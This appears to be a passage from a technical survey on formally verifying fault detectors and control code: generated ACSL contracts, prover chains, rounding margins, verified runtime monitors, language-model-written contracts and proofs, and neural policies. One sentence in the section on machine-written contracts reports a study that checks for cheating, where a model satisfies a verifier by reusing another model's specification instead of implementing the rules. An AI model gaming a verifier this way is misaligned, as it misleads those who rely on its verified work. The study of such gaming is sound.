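Writing these annotations by hand would be hopeless for a real controller. Credible autocoding generates them together with the code. *Verification and Validation of Convex Optimization Algorithms for Model Predictive Control* (2020) defines it as generating an implementation of a model along with evidence, open to formal checking, that the code implements the model correctly. For the helicopter the chain has five links:

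1. The engineer draws the controller and detector in Simulink, a graphical tool for block diagrams, and adds special blocks that hold the ellipsoids and the plant equations.
2. An extended code generator produces C in which each relevant line carries a contract, plus a hint about which of the two rules proves it.
3. Frama-C's WP plug-in turns each contract into a logical formula and disposes of the easy ones with its internal prover.
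4. Why3, a translation tool, converts the remaining formulas into theorems for PVS.
5. PVS, a theorem prover that normally needs a person to guide it, follows a prepared script for the rule named in the hint.

After the last line of a pass, the generator has an ellipsoid that is certain to contain the new state. The proof also requires this ellipsoid to fit inside the original one. Wang and colleagues report that their PVS library could not yet check this, so a separate numerical program does, with guaranteed bounds on its own rounding errors.

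A design mistake also shows up in that comparison. To test the chain, they flipped the sign of one gain in a small two-state controller. This changes a coefficient from 0.499 to 1.501, so the first state grows by half at each pass instead of halving. Every line still had a correct contract, because the rules correctly propagated the wrong design. But the check fails because the ellipsoid at the end of the pass reaches 57.9 in the first state and doesn't fit inside the starting ellipsoid, which limits that state to 38.5.

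The chain is limited in scale and coverage. In *Verifiable Control System Development for Gas Turbine Engines*, Pakmehr, Wang and colleagues (2013) applied it to a jet-engine controller with 11 states, where the matrices in the annotations are numbered past 560. To make the design compatible with the tools, they had to rebuild large parts of it from simpler blocks and remove a one-sample delay. They judged from simulations that these changes made no noticeable difference to performance. The proof applies to the altered design, so the engine should use that design.

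Wang and colleagues generated annotated code for the helicopter detector. They describe the proof tools as "readily available", since the annotations have the same form as those for controllers, but they don't report how many formulas were proved and how many were left open. The paper therefore shows that the contracts can be generated and makes it likely that most of them could be proved, but it does not document a completed proof.

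For such a record one has to look at controllers. Khalife, Garoche and Farhood (2025), in *Formally Proving Invariant Systemic Properties of Control Programs Using Ghost Code*, annotated four systems with a newer version of the method that allows for rounding errors, and report that the provers settled every formula:

| System | Formulas proved |
|---|---|
| Path-following controller for a small unmanned aircraft | 24 of 24 |
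| Path-following controller for an underwater vehicle | 24 of 24 |
| Hovercraft with four thrusters, controller and plant together | 11 of 11 |
| Two rotating masses joined by a spring, controller and plant together | 8 of 8, then 7 of 7 |

The printed logs for the first two match to the millisecond, which suggests that one is a copy of the other. The mathematics is the same as for a fault detector, although none of the four programs is one. Khalife and colleagues also warn that their main prover is unpredictable and sometimes fails to prove a property they have already established by other means.

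Language models may make contracts less work to write. *AutoACSL* (2026) combines a language model with static analysis of the code and feeds failed proofs back to the model. It produced verifiable contracts for 98 per cent of 604 C programs, and the tools fully proved 96 per cent of those contracts. A proved contract can still be weak, though. For example, any prover would accept the bound of 1.25 in the one-line loop.

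### What the certificate takes for granted

Pakmehr and colleagues divide ACSL annotations into invariants, which need a proof, and assumptions about the environment, which are accepted without one. The assumptions for the helicopter's detector include three large ones.

One assumption is that the commands to the loop stay within a stated bound, like `u` in the one-line loop. Writing such a bound takes care, as a toy example in the jet-engine paper happens to show. The example assumes `input <= 1`, copies the input into `x`, and then requires `x*x <= 1` at the start of a loop. An input of −5 satisfies the assumption but breaks the requirement, because `x*x` is then 25.

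Another assumption is that someone has already verified that the closed loop, meaning the plant together with its controller, is stable. Esna Ashari and Feron need this even though the controller's input cancels from the error equation, because the estimate x̂ follows the plant's state. If that state diverges, so does x̂, and the program's variables grow without limit while the error between the two stays small. Neural policies usually lack the stability proof that comes with a conventional linear controller.

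The third assumption is that the linear model is correct, which the contracts express as an equation between the real plant state and the ghost state. Khalife and colleagues loosen it by giving the ghost plant uncertain coefficients. If a coefficient is 0.5 + δ, with δ unknown but at most 0.1 in size, the annotation writes the product as 0.5x + v, where v can be any number with v² ≤ 0.01x². This is another quadratic condition, so it fits into the same kind of matrix inequality. Their hovercraft model is a good approximation only while the heading error stays below 30 degrees, and the invariant ellipsoid keeps the error below 14.3 degrees. The model therefore stays within its valid range if the vehicle starts inside the ellipsoid and the disturbances stay within their bounds.

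All the helicopter proofs also treat computer arithmetic as exact.

The certificate covers only what Esna Ashari and Feron call "bounded data", meaning signals within stated size limits, but these limits can measure size in different ways. The bound on u in the one-line loop is a peak bound, which applies at each moment and can hold forever. The helicopter's bound of 116 r_th, or 23.2 at a threshold of 0.2, applies to the 2-norm, the square root of the signal's squared values added up over time. A constant fault of size 1, in the model's units, has a 2-norm equal to the square root of its duration in seconds, so after about nine minutes it exceeds the limit and the guarantee no longer covers it.

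### Silence is easier to prove than an alarm

A nominal ellipsoid rules out false alarms if every error inside it gives a residual below the threshold. This is an extra condition on P and ζ that invariance does not imply. The largest residual in the ellipsoid is √(ζ λ_max(CP⁻¹Cᵀ)), where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue. With the matrix P that Esna Ashari and Feron publish for the helicopter, and ζ = 0.379, it is 2.08, about ten times the threshold of 0.2. The ellipsoid would rule out false alarms on its own only if ζ were at most 0.0035.

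The guarantee that the helicopter's detector raises no alarm therefore depends on the gain of 0.0086, which bounds the 2-norm of the residual over the whole flight. This bound suits a detector that accumulates the squared residual. The paper has a separate lemma for a detector that compares each reading with the threshold, but the helicopter calculation does not apply it to the residual. A designer can fix this by adding the condition on CP⁻¹Cᵀ to the search for P.

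Knowing that the error lies in the faulty ellipsoid does not prove that a fault will cause an alarm. The ellipsoid is centred on zero, so it contains e = 0, where the residual is zero and the detector raises no alarm. Its invariance does show that the error stays bounded under any fault within the assumed limit, which matters for the safety of the software but not for detection.

Esna Ashari and Feron treat the system as faulty when the error stays inside the larger ellipsoid but leaves the smaller, nominal one at some time. Some error trajectory can leave the nominal ellipsoid, but a given fault may not drive the error out. The error can also leave without raising an alarm. With the printed P, for example, an error of 4.2 in the elevation's rate of change and zero in every other component lies outside the nominal ellipsoid, but the residual at that moment is zero because the sensors read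 only angles.

The gain of 0.0086 is an upper limit on how strongly a fault can show in the residual, so an engineer can use it to identify faults that are certainly too small to cause an alarm. Larger faults may cause one, but the engineer needs a lower limit to guarantee that they will.

The scalar detector shows what such a proof looks like. Suppose a fault of at least 0.25 begins when the error is somewhere in its nominal interval. The disturbance can cancel at most 0.1 of it, so

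e(k+1) ≥ 0.4 e(k) + 0.15

In the worst case, the error starts at −0.167. After one step it is at least 0.083, and after two it is at least 0.183, which is above the threshold of 0.167. The contract's precondition is therefore that the fault has been at least 0.25 for two steps, and its postcondition is that the alarm is on. This contract is no harder to verify than the others, but its precondition sets a minimum size for the fault, whereas every bound in the helicopter's annotations is a maximum.

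For systems with many variables, the corresponding quantity is the smallest ratio of residual to fault. *Robust Multivariate Detection and Estimation with Fault Frequency Content Information* (2023) calls it the H₋ index and requires it to exceed a chosen positive number over a chosen range of frequencies, which guarantees a minimum sensitivity to the worst-case fault in that range. Over all frequencies, the index would be zero for the helicopter, because a fault that alternates fast enough averages out before it moves the arm. Varga uses a less strict index, which measures each fault at the frequency where it shows most strongly and takes the smallest of these values. This index is positive exactly when every fault shows up in the residual at some frequency, but a fault that acts at another frequency may still go unnoticed.

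Some detection schemes do come with the missing kind of theorem. *Fault Detection and Isolation of Uncertain Nonlinear Parabolic PDE Systems* (2022) proves, for systems whose state varies over space as well as time, that the residual must cross the threshold if the fault stays above a stated size for long enough. That size is twice the sum of two constants of the scheme, much as a constant fault in the scalar example has to exceed twice the largest disturbance.

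Esna Ashari and Feron's paper contains something close to a proof of detection. To check how fast the observer reacts, they apply a step fault of size one and draw an ellipsoid around the nonzero value at which the error settles. The error must stay inside this ellipsoid after the settling time, which is at most 0.85 seconds for the helicopter. In the scalar example, a constant fault of 0.25 eventually confines the error to the interval from 0.25 to 0.583. This whole interval is above the threshold, so its invariance proves an alarm. But the set's location depends on the fault, which the designer doesn't know. A complete detection proof would therefore have to cover a family of such sets, one for each fault above the minimum size.

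### Two printed matrices that fail a check by hand

For the sliding-mode observer, Esna Ashari and Feron split the error into a part e₁ that the sensors do not see and a part e_y that they do, and annotate the code with

e₁ᵀP₁e₁ + e_yᵀP₂e_y ≤ β

The printed P₁ is diagonal, with entries −0.5007, −0.5011 and −0.0456. Alegre and colleagues require the matrix of an ellipsoid to have no negative eigenvalues, but all three eigenvalues of P₁ are negative. An error of 1,000 in the first component contributes −500,700 to the left side, so it satisfies the condition. The set is unbounded, so a proof that the error stays in it would not establish stability.

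The printed P₁ seems to have a sign error. The equation that defines P₁ also involves a matrix A₁₁, which the theory requires to be stable. With the printed signs, the diagonal entries of A₁₁ would have to be about 1, 1 and 11, making the matrix unstable. Reversing the signs of P₁ gives entries of about −1, −1 and −11, which are consistent with a stable matrix.

The output observer has a similar problem. Its Lyapunov function eᵀPe should decrease over time when there is no fault, but the matrix the paper prints for its rate of change gives a positive rate of 0.515 when the elevation and its rate of change are both off by 1. The matrix's entries match PA + AᵀP, where A is the plant's matrix, but the formula for the observer's error should use A − LC instead of A. Neither slip affects the theory or the flight tests, but both affect the numbers that would go into the annotations.

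The final comparison of ellipsoids would probably catch such a slip if it led to a set that the code doesn't preserve. But the tools don't check axioms, so they would accept a false one. Khalife and colleagues use an axiom for the two rotating masses, to state that a five-by-five matrix has no negative eigenvalues. They suggest establishing this beforehand, either with another theorem prover or by computing the eigenvalues numerically. For P₁, checking the diagonal would have been enough.

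## From proved source code to the monitor that runs

Even if the provers verified every formula for the helicopter's detector and every printed matrix were correct, the processor would still round numbers that the proof treats as exact. The program on board might also differ from the design, and the contract might specify the wrong property.

### Rounding as one more disturbance

Wang and colleagues list the switch from real to floating-point numbers among the reasons detector software can depart from its theory. A floating-point number keeps a fixed number of significant digits, so most operations round their result. *Verification and Validation of Convex Optimization Algorithms for Model Predictive Control* uses the standard error model, in which a double-precision operation is off by at most 2⁻⁵³ of its result, or about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶. (Extremely small results need separate treatment.) In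 single precision, which many small controllers use, the bound is 2⁻²⁴, or about 6 × 10⁻⁸.

Even errors this small break a proof that has no slack, such as the one for the one-line loop, x = 0.5x + 0.5u. If rounding can add up to ε in each pass, the state may end at 1 + ε, outside the interval from −1 to 1. A slightly wider interval repairs the proof. If |x| is at most 1 + 2ε before the pass, it is at most

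0.5(1 + 2ε) + 0.5 + ε = 1 + 2ε

afterwards. The errors don't pile up, because each pass halves whatever the earlier ones left behind.

The same margin works for the scalar detector. Each update of its estimate has a rounding error of at most ε, which adds to the disturbance in the error equation, so the largest healthy residual grows from 0.1/0.6 to (0.1 + ε)/0.6. If the code uses single precision and all its numbers stay below 100, each rounding adds an error of at most 0.000006. Four roundings matter in each update (the stored constant 0.9, a multiplication and two additions), so ε is below 0.00003. The threshold therefore has to rise from 0.16667 to 0.16672, a difference too small to notice in flight.

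But the calculation relied on the bound of 100 on the state, which the proof in exact arithmetic did not need. Above 8.4 million, neighbouring single-precision numbers are one unit apart. A position in millimetres reaches that value at 8.4 kilometres, and beyond it rounding alone can put the estimate off by 0.5, three times the threshold. The known input still cancels from the error equation, but a controller that lets the state grow can cause false alarms through rounding. This is another reason the detector's proof needs a stable closed loop.

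With many variables, the margin goes into the matrix inequality. Garoche (2016), in *Formal verification of controller implementation*, writes it as

AᵀPA − P + |noise| ⪯ 0

so that the ellipsoid must shrink by more than the rounding in one pass can add. His team checked this outside Frama-C, in a separate calculation. Khalife and colleagues moved the correction into the contracts: they prove the invariant over the real numbers, then adjust the preconditions and postconditions for rounding, without changing the controller's executable code.

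*Proof-Carrying Evolution* (2026) does something similar for controllers that steer docking and pursuit manoeuvres. It treats measurement noise and rounding as two more bounded disturbances, and all 24 designs it re-examined kept their certificates with the original gains. The Lean proof assistant checks that the bounds hold for every permitted sequence of errors. The proof assumes the bound on rounding error, so someone still has to argue that the flight computer stays within it.

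A rounding margin doesn't protect against NaN ("not a number"), a special floating-point value that results from operations such as 0/0. Once a NaN gets into the observer's estimate, every later estimate and residual is NaN. Any ordering comparison with NaN is false, so a detector that tests whether |r| > 0.167 never raises the alarm again. The fix is to raise the alarm unless |r| ≤ 0.167. The two tests are equivalent for real numbers, so a proof over the reals holds for either.

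### Proving that the generated code matches the specification

The helicopter's C code comes from a generator, and generators have bugs. One remedy is to have the generator write annotations that a verifier checks. Another is to compare the finished code with the specification directly.

Finkbeiner, Oswald and colleagues (2020) took the first route in *Verified Rust Monitors for Lola Specifications*. In Lola, a designer describes a monitor as a set of streams, which are values that update at every time step. A drone monitor might raise an alarm when the altitude is below 200 in three consecutive readings. The compiler turns the Lola description into a Rust program with contracts and loop invariants, which the verification toolkit Viper checks.

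The difficulty is that Lola's semantics refers to the entire history of each stream, while the program overwrites all but the last few values. The compiler therefore adds a ghost memory, which records every value and exists only for the proof, like the ghost plants in the helicopter's annotations. The loop invariant is that each value still in the working memory equals the matching entry in the ghost memory.

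Compilation took less than ten milliseconds. Verification on a dual-core machine took far longer, and for the most complicated specification it was unreliable:

| Specification | Verification time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Drone altitude | Median 225 seconds, always under 10 minutes | Proved |
| Network traffic | Median about 15 minutes, longest run almost 90 | Proved |
| Drone flight phases, rewritten without division | 6 to 16 minutes when it succeeded | Four runs succeeded, two did not finish within three hours, four crashed or left assertions unproved |

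Finkbeiner and colleagues had to rewrite the flight-phase specification because Viper found an error in it. The original computed the sensor's frequency as 1 divided by the time since the last reading. Two readings with the same timestamp would have made the monitor divide by zero, which could have caused it to fail.

*Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2025) takes the second route for Copilot, a monitoring language that NASA uses on experimental drones and rovers. Copilot's compiler translates specifications into C. A tool called CopilotVerifier runs alongside the compiler and proves that the C program and the specification call the same alarm functions at the same steps with the same arguments.

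The proof shows by induction over time steps that the two programs start in matching states, that one step from any pair of matching states leads to another matching pair, and that both programs raise the same alarms during that step. For a thermostat that averages its last five readings, the starting states produce five formulas and the step produces 44, of which 30 only check that the code stays within array bounds.

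The tool took just under a year to build and has 1,854 lines of code, plus 871 lines added to an existing library. It exposed eight problems in Copilot, including reads outside an array and C code that did not compile. In one case, the C code returned 1 for the sign of zero, while the specification returned 0. Scott and colleagues think randomized testing would probably have missed some of the memory errors.

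For a monitor that warns when an unmanned aircraft comes too close to another one, CopilotVerifier proved the main formula in under a second, despite its heavy use of floating-point arithmetic. It is this fast because it treats each floating-point operation as a black box and only checks that the specification and the compiled code apply the same operations in the same order. This check is sound, but it does not bound the rounding error, so a detector would still need a separate argument for its rounding margin. The check is also fragile. If a specification divides two constant streams, the C compiler computes the quotient in advance, so the operations no longer match and the proof fails.

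Both projects verify each generated program separately instead of proving the compiler correct for all programs, and both leave some steps unverified. CopilotVerifier analyses the code that the C compiler Clang produces with optimization switched off. Users who then compile the same source with optimization for the real machine have to rely on Clang to preserve its meaning. Users also have to make sure that the functions the monitor calls when it raises an alarm do not overwrite the monitor's memory. For monitors that flew on drones at NASA's Langley Research Center, the team combined the equivalence proof with randomized tests for crashes and memory use.

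The Copilot project has also tried contracts in C, with Frama-C as the verifier, but people sometimes had to edit the generated contracts by hand before the proofs succeeded. For an existing compiler and a small budget, the direct comparison seems the better choice. Annotations, however, can state properties that the designer's specification doesn't contain, such as an ellipsoid for the observer's error.

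### A verified alarm that cannot go off

Viper verified the network monitor in the table. One of its alarms, "Workload too high", should go off when a counter called `workload` exceeds 25. In the printed specification, `workload` grows by one whenever another counter, `count`, is above 200, and otherwise returns to zero. But `count` resets to zero after reaching 202, so it is above 200 for only two steps at a time. `workload` therefore never exceeds 2, and the alarm never sounds. The proof is still correct, because the Rust program computes exactly the streams in the specification.

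The flight-phase monitor has a similar problem in a place that matters more here, because it works much like a residual detector. It compares a drone's velocity with a reference velocity and raises an alarm if

(reference x − actual x) + (reference y − actual y) > 10.

If the drone should hover but moves at 50 in both directions, the sum is −100 and this alarm stays off. Errors of +50 in one direction and −50 in the other sum to zero. Simplifying the specifications for publication may have introduced both flaws, but no proof of the code could have revealed them.

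The scalar detector shows how a weak contract hides a bad design. With gain L and no fault, its error obeys

e(k+1) = (0.9 − L) e(k) + w(k), with |w| ≤ 0.1.

The contract "if |e| ≤ 1 before the update, then |e| ≤ 1 after it" holds for the intended gain of 0.5. It also holds for a gain of zero, because 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 = 1, even though an observer with zero gain does not use its sensors. That observer fails the tighter contract, which replaces 1 with 0.167 in both bounds, because its error could grow from 0.167 to 0.25 in one step.

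Contracts also don't cover every requirement. Amilon, Sevenhuijsen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Contract Based Verification of Non-functional Requirements for Embedded Automotive C Code* that code verified with Frama-C's WP tool can still call unsafe functions or use uninitialized variables. A detector could compute its residual as its contract requires and also call a routine in another module that switches off the warning light. Amilon and colleagues drew up 17 rules for control software in Scania trucks. One rule is that a module may call only the outside functions on an approved list. They also wrote a Frama-C plug-in that checks some of the rules.

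### When a language model writes the contract

Language models now write contracts that provers accept most of the time. With *AutoACSL*, at least 88 per cent of the contracts from each of four models were fully proved. But the tool derives each contract from the code. It works out what the function returns on each path and asks the model to state it. If the code has a wrong sign, the contract will probably have the same wrong sign, and the proof will succeed. The evaluation judged the contracts' thoroughness mainly by the number of formulas they generate (16 on average for the best model), and also by manual inspection of a sample. The number of formulas also rises when the program is more complicated.

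*AutoFraming* (2026) gives an example of how a proof rate can hide an incomplete contract. Frama-C fully proved a machine-written contract for a parsing function, although the contract covered only part of what the function should do. Its precondition was too narrow, and a contract guarantees nothing about inputs that its precondition excludes. A detector's contract would have the same flaw if it assumed that there are no disturbances, which would make it very easy to prove that there are no false alarms.

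A model can also misunderstand the task. In a case from *SWE-Proof* (2026), an agent had to specify code that handles invalid dates. It treated two kinds of rejection as one in the specification, wrote an implementation that did the same, and had the result verified in 15 seconds. The same model made the same mistake in a separate run, so asking it twice and comparing the answers would not have revealed the error.

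One way to judge whether a contract is adequate is to have people read it. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) reports that the developers of SpecGen, a tool for Java that verified 72.5 per cent of 385 programs, assessed its contracts this way. *From Natural Language to Verified C* (2026) automates part of this judgement by counting a result as a success only if WP proves the code and a second check finds that the contract preserves real content from the original requirement.

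A more mechanical method, used in *SpecRL* (2026), is to feed a contract plausible but incorrect outputs and measure the share it rejects. If a function should return the largest number in an array, but its contract requires only that the result is not negative, many wrong results would pass. *When Verification Is Not Agreement* (2026) alters the conditions in a specification and checks whether the contract detects the change, much as setting the gain to zero exposed the weak contract above. It also looks for cheating, where the model writing the implementation satisfies the verifier by calling the formula in another model's specification instead of working out the rules itself.

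For a residual detector, the obvious faulty variants to check against the contract are a zero gain, a flipped sign and a threshold ten times too high. If any of them satisfies the contract, the contract is too weak. This check covers only the mistakes somebody thought of, but it takes minutes and needs no flight data.

Contracts written by people are not a reliable standard either. In *CASP*, Hertzberg, Sevenhuijsen and colleagues (2025) searched public code for self-contained C files with ACSL annotations and found 1,180. Frama-C could verify only 292 of them unmodified. A language model repaired another 177, and the team then extracted 506 function-contract pairs and inspected each by hand.

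### When a language model writes the proof

Letting a model write proofs is much safer than letting it write contracts, because a checker rejects a faulty proof, while a faulty contract can pass without warning.

Xu, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Theorem Proving for Verification Conditions*, tested language models on 600 formulas from verification projects, half of them from real C software such as the Linux kernel and a drone autopilot. They deliberately chose hard formulas, of which conventional automatic provers could solve only 22 per cent. The best language model proved 2.08 per cent at the first attempt. The general-purpose models tested date from 2025, so this result is better read as a lower bound for current models than as an estimate.

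The score is low partly because of the form of the formulas. *Automated Lemma Discovery in Agentic Program Verification* (2026) shows how a simple loop invariant about a pointer that moves two places per pass becomes a long formula full of details about Frama-C's memory model. Success also depends on hints from the programmer. When Xu and colleagues deleted the intermediate assertions and lemmas from a set of worked examples, the success rate of the strongest automatic strategy fell from about 99 to 62 per cent. The line-by-line ellipsoids in the helicopter's code are hints of this kind. Only 18 of the 600 formulas involve floating-point arithmetic, so the benchmark barely tests the kind of proof a detector needs once rounding is taken into account.

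### Checking an assumption while the machine runs

Some preconditions, such as the bound |u| ≤ 1 in the one-line loop, have no proof because they concern the world outside the code. Runtime assertion checking turns such a condition into a test that the program performs as it runs. Garoche describes a Frama-C plug-in for this, E-ACSL, which inserts C code that evaluates the annotations during execution. Take the line

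```
/*@ assert u*u <= 1; */
```

The plug-in turns this comment into something like

```
if (!(u*u <= 1)) report_failure();
```

Garoche mentions the plug-in as a way to check properties on a test bench, but a designer can also leave such checks in the finished program. The proof covers every run in which the condition holds, and the check detects the first moment when it doesn't. Until then the theorem applies, regardless of what computed u. This check also catches a NaN, because the comparison is then false, which triggers the failure report.

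Several assumptions from the proofs above can be checked this way. The Lola monitor could test that two timestamps differ before it divides. With CopilotVerifier, the user must sometimes assume that an input is never the largest possible integer, so that adding 1 cannot overflow. One comparison per step would test that assumption. The rounding margin for the scalar detector depends on all numbers staying below 100, which the program can also test.

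An ellipsoid takes a little more work. The annotations that Garoche shows use axioms to define membership in the ellipsoid. A computer can't execute axioms, so the designer has to write out the inequality x̂ᵀPx̂ ≤ 1 as ordinary arithmetic. For the helicopter's six-number estimate, that requires 42 multiplications, which take a negligible part of a control cycle.

A program cannot run such a test for a condition on a value it never receives. The helicopter's program cannot compare the plant's true state with the ghost plant's, because the sensors report only three of the state's six numbers. The scalar detector cannot check its bound of 0.1 on the disturbance, because the residual limits only the sum of disturbance and fault.

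The designer also has to decide beforehand what takes over when a check fails in flight. On a test bench, a failed assertion can stop the program, but stopping it in flight would leave the motors without commands.

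## What changes when a neural policy drives the plant

The motor commands cancel out of the observer's error equation, so the equation contains no controller terms. An engineer can therefore replace the helicopter's linear controller with a neural policy and keep part of the detector's proof unchanged.

### What carries over

Suppose two copies of a machine start with the same observer error and meet the same disturbances and the same fault, one under a linear controller and the other under a neural policy. Their states may differ widely, but their residuals agree at every step. In the scalar example,

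x(k+1) = 0.9 x(k) + u(k) + w(k) + f(k), with |w| ≤ 0.1,

the threshold of 0.167 still rules out false alarms, and a constant fault above 0.2 still triggers an alarm. The network may have a hundred parameters or a billion, and its owner may retrain it every night. *Analysis, detection and control of secure and safe cyber-physical control systems* (2026) derives a general version of this for linear control loops. Faults and disturbances act on a part of the loop's behaviour that is separate from its nominal response, so the output residual is enough to detect a fault.

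The cancellation requires the observer to receive the same command as the plant, and a neural policy makes this easy to get wrong. Engineers often clip a network's output to the actuator's range, as Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026) do in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*. If the policy outputs 7 and the limit is 5, the plant receives 5. If the observer still receives 7, the difference looks like a constant fault of −2 and triggers the alarm on a healthy machine. The observer should therefore receive the clipped command.

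### A wrong command leaves no residual

Without disturbances, a policy that outputs 5 at every step, whatever it measures, drives the state from rest to 5, 9.5 and 13.55, and then toward 50. If the machine breaks at 10, it breaks on the third step. The observer receives the same 5 and predicts the same climb, so the residual never exceeds 0.167, even with disturbances. The residual only measures departures from the model, and the model contains no information about which states are dangerous.

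Lowering the threshold or improving the model would not help. With a perfect model and no disturbance, the residual would be exactly zero all the way to 50. It would also be zero in the crash states that Prebet and colleagues found in their trained car policies, as long as the car obeys its equations. Because a bad decision is not a fault in the detector's sense, catching one requires an action check that compares the command with a safety requirement.

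### The precondition that a network does not supply

The helicopter's contracts start from an ellipsoid for the closed loop, which Wang and colleagues compute before they generate the code. The ellipsoid covers the plant's six states and two integrators in the controller. Because the controller's output is a linear formula, the code generator can turn this ellipsoid into a bound on the command u. The bounds on u and x then give a bound on the estimate x̂.

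This chain fails at its first step when the controller is a neural network. The network's hidden neurons apply a nonlinear function to their inputs, commonly ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Neither of the generator's two rules for ellipsoids covers such a function. A bounding ellipsoid may not even exist, since a trained policy can let the state grow without bound.

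Take an unstable plant, x(k+1) = 1.2 x(k) + u(k) + w(k) + f(k), and an observer with a gain of 0.7. The error then obeys e(k+1) = 0.5 e(k) + w(k) + f(k), which gives a threshold of 0.2. If the policy outputs zero when it should push back, a state of 1 grows to about 1,470 in 40 steps. The estimate follows it and is never off by more than 0.2. In exact arithmetic the detector still raises no false alarm. But after 88 steps, less than a second at 100 steps per second, the state passes 8.4 million, where single-precision rounding alone can cause one. (A real machine would have hit something long before.)

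If the engineer supplies the ellipsoid for the error e directly, the annotations can still bound e, but not the detector's own variables. For an unverified network, the contracts can soundly include little more than this bound.

### Outside the region where the linear model holds

The linear helicopter model is accurate near the normal operating point, and the manufacturer's controller is meant to keep the machine close to that point. A neural policy may have been worth training because it works further from it. In one of Wei and colleagues' simulations, a motor with limited torque balances a pendulum upright. The largest invariant set they report for a conventional linear controller covers 23 per cent of the states under study, compared with between 72 and 75 per cent for their neural controllers.

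A linear model of that pendulum replaces the sine of the angle with the angle itself. At 0.1 radians from upright, this changes the torque due to gravity by 0.0016 newton metres. At 1 radian the change is 1.56, more than 15 times the oscillating outside torque of 0.1 in the simulation. An observer with the linear model would treat this difference as an unknown input. Its residual would then depend on where the policy steers the pendulum, even though u still cancels, and a healthy pendulum could set off the alarm. A larger threshold can absorb the mismatch, but it makes the detector less sensitive.

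### Faults that need a large command to show

The claim that the residual is the same under any controller also fails for faults whose size depends on the command. A weakened actuator is one such fault. In the scalar example, an actuator that delivers 30 per cent of its command produces f = −0.7u. A constant fault is certain to trigger the alarm only above 0.2, so the constant command has to exceed

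0.2/0.7 = 0.286.

A cautious policy that holds its output at 0.2 produces a fault of only −0.14, which a disturbance of 0.1 in the opposite direction can hide indefinitely. The reckless policy that always outputs 5 produces a fault of −3.5, which triggers the alarm after one step. If the actuator still delivers 95 per cent of its command, the constant command would have to exceed 4 to guarantee an alarm.

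As a result, the absence of an alarm is stronger evidence at some moments than at others. If the detector raises no alarm during a step, the disturbance and the fault together were at most 0.233 in size, so the fault alone was at most 0.333. If the command was 5, the actuator must have delivered at least 93 per cent of it. If the command was 0.3, a fault of that size would exceed the whole command, so we can't conclude anything about the actuator from that step. A log without alarms is therefore weak evidence that the actuators work if the policy hardly moves them. The program receives u, so it could, for example, record when a command was last large enough to expose a given loss of strength.

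### When feedback hides a fault

Esna Ashari and Feron warn that feedback makes faults harder to detect, which is true for someone who watches only the plant's output. A constant fault of 0.3 moves the state of the uncontrolled scalar plant to 3. With the feedback u = −0.8x, the state settles at 0.333, one ninth of that value. But the residual settles at 0.3/0.6 = 0.5 in both cases, well above the threshold.

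Feedback can hide a fault from a residual detector if the fault changes the plant's coefficients. If the 0.9 in the scalar plant becomes 0.95, the change acts as a fault of 0.05x, and a controller that keeps x near zero also keeps the fault near zero. *Online input design for discrimination of linear models using concave minimization* (2024) shows this effect in a simulated feedback loop. During normal operation, the monitor could not reliably identify which of several candidate models described the plant. With an added test input of limited energy, it identified the right model within 400 steps. Adding such an input to a neural loop is riskier because an unverified policy may react badly to the resulting disturbance.

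Some networks learn to compensate for faults, which makes the faults even harder to detect from the machine's performance. Taheri, Chung and Hadaegh (2025), in *Closing the Loop Inside Neural Networks*, train a network on simulated actuator failures and add its output to that of a conventional controller. Their test case is a spacecraft that turns with four reaction wheels. During operation, an adaptation rule adjusts one layer of the network, and they prove that the tracking error stays bounded under unknown losses of actuator strength.

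Ideal compensation for an actuator that delivers 30 per cent of its command multiplies the command by 1/0.3, so the plant receives the input that the conventional controller commanded. (The formula printed in the paper is missing a factor. As printed, it would cancel the entire command when the actuators are healthy and there is no disturbance.) Suppose the conventional controller commands 0.1 in the scalar example. Without compensation, the fault is −0.07 and may go unnoticed. With compensation, the command rises to 0.333 and the fault to −0.233, which is large enough to guarantee an alarm if it persists. Better compensation by the network therefore makes this fault less visible in the machine's behaviour but more visible in the residual, until the command reaches the actuator's limit.

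In *Cerebellar-Inspired Residual Control for Fault Recovery*, Jayasinghe, Gontero and colleagues (2026) leave the trained policy unchanged and add a bounded correction that grows when performance stays low. (They call this correction a "residual", but it is unrelated to a fault detector's residual.) Under moderate faults, it raised the performance score of a simulated running robot by up to 66 per cent and that of a simulated humanoid by up to 53 per cent. This improvement would make the fault harder to detect from the score alone, but Jayasinghe and colleagues interpret a persistently large correction as a sign that the machine no longer matches the conditions the policy was trained for.

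### Bounding the loop again

Restoring the missing precondition requires a proof that the plant and the network together stay within a known set. For a stable plant, limiting the input is enough, so nobody has to analyse the network. In the scalar example, if a clipping step keeps |u| at or below 5 and there is no fault, the state never exceeds 5.1/0.1 = 51 once it starts within that range. All the detector's numbers then stay below 100, as the rounding margin for its threshold requires.

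The same limit fails for the unstable plant with the factor 1.2. At a state of 25, the plant's own growth is 5 per step, so without help from disturbances, no permitted input can bring the state back from beyond that point. Below 25 the policy could push back, but the limit doesn't require it to. The linear helicopter model has this problem too, because all its poles are at zero and even a small constant command makes an angle change faster and faster.

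One remedy is to replace each neuron with an inequality that it always satisfies. Let the policy for the unstable plant be a single neuron, u = −tanh(x). The function tanh levels off at 1, and for states between −4.4 and 4.4 its value v always lies between 0.227x and x. As a formula,

(v − 0.227x)(x − v) ≥ 0.

The next state is 1.2x − v + w, so its size is at most 0.973 × 4.4 + 0.1 = 4.38. The interval from −4.4 to 4.4 is therefore invariant under this policy. The inequality is a quadratic constraint, like the one Khalife and colleagues use for uncertain coefficients, and it fits into the same kind of matrix inequality as the ellipsoids. A real network needs at least one constraint per neuron. The proof then has to cover every function that satisfies the constraints, not only the network, so it may fail even when the loop is stable.

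Such proofs work for small networks. In *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) write that the matrix methods and two other families of exact or nearly exact solvers typically scale poorly because they make little use of graphics processors. They instead combine the plant, the policy and a Lyapunov function V into one formula. The verifier computes a linear bound on how much V can rise in one step from anywhere in a box of states. If the bound is negative, V falls throughout the box. Otherwise, the verifier splits the box and tries again. It processes tens of thousands of boxes at once.

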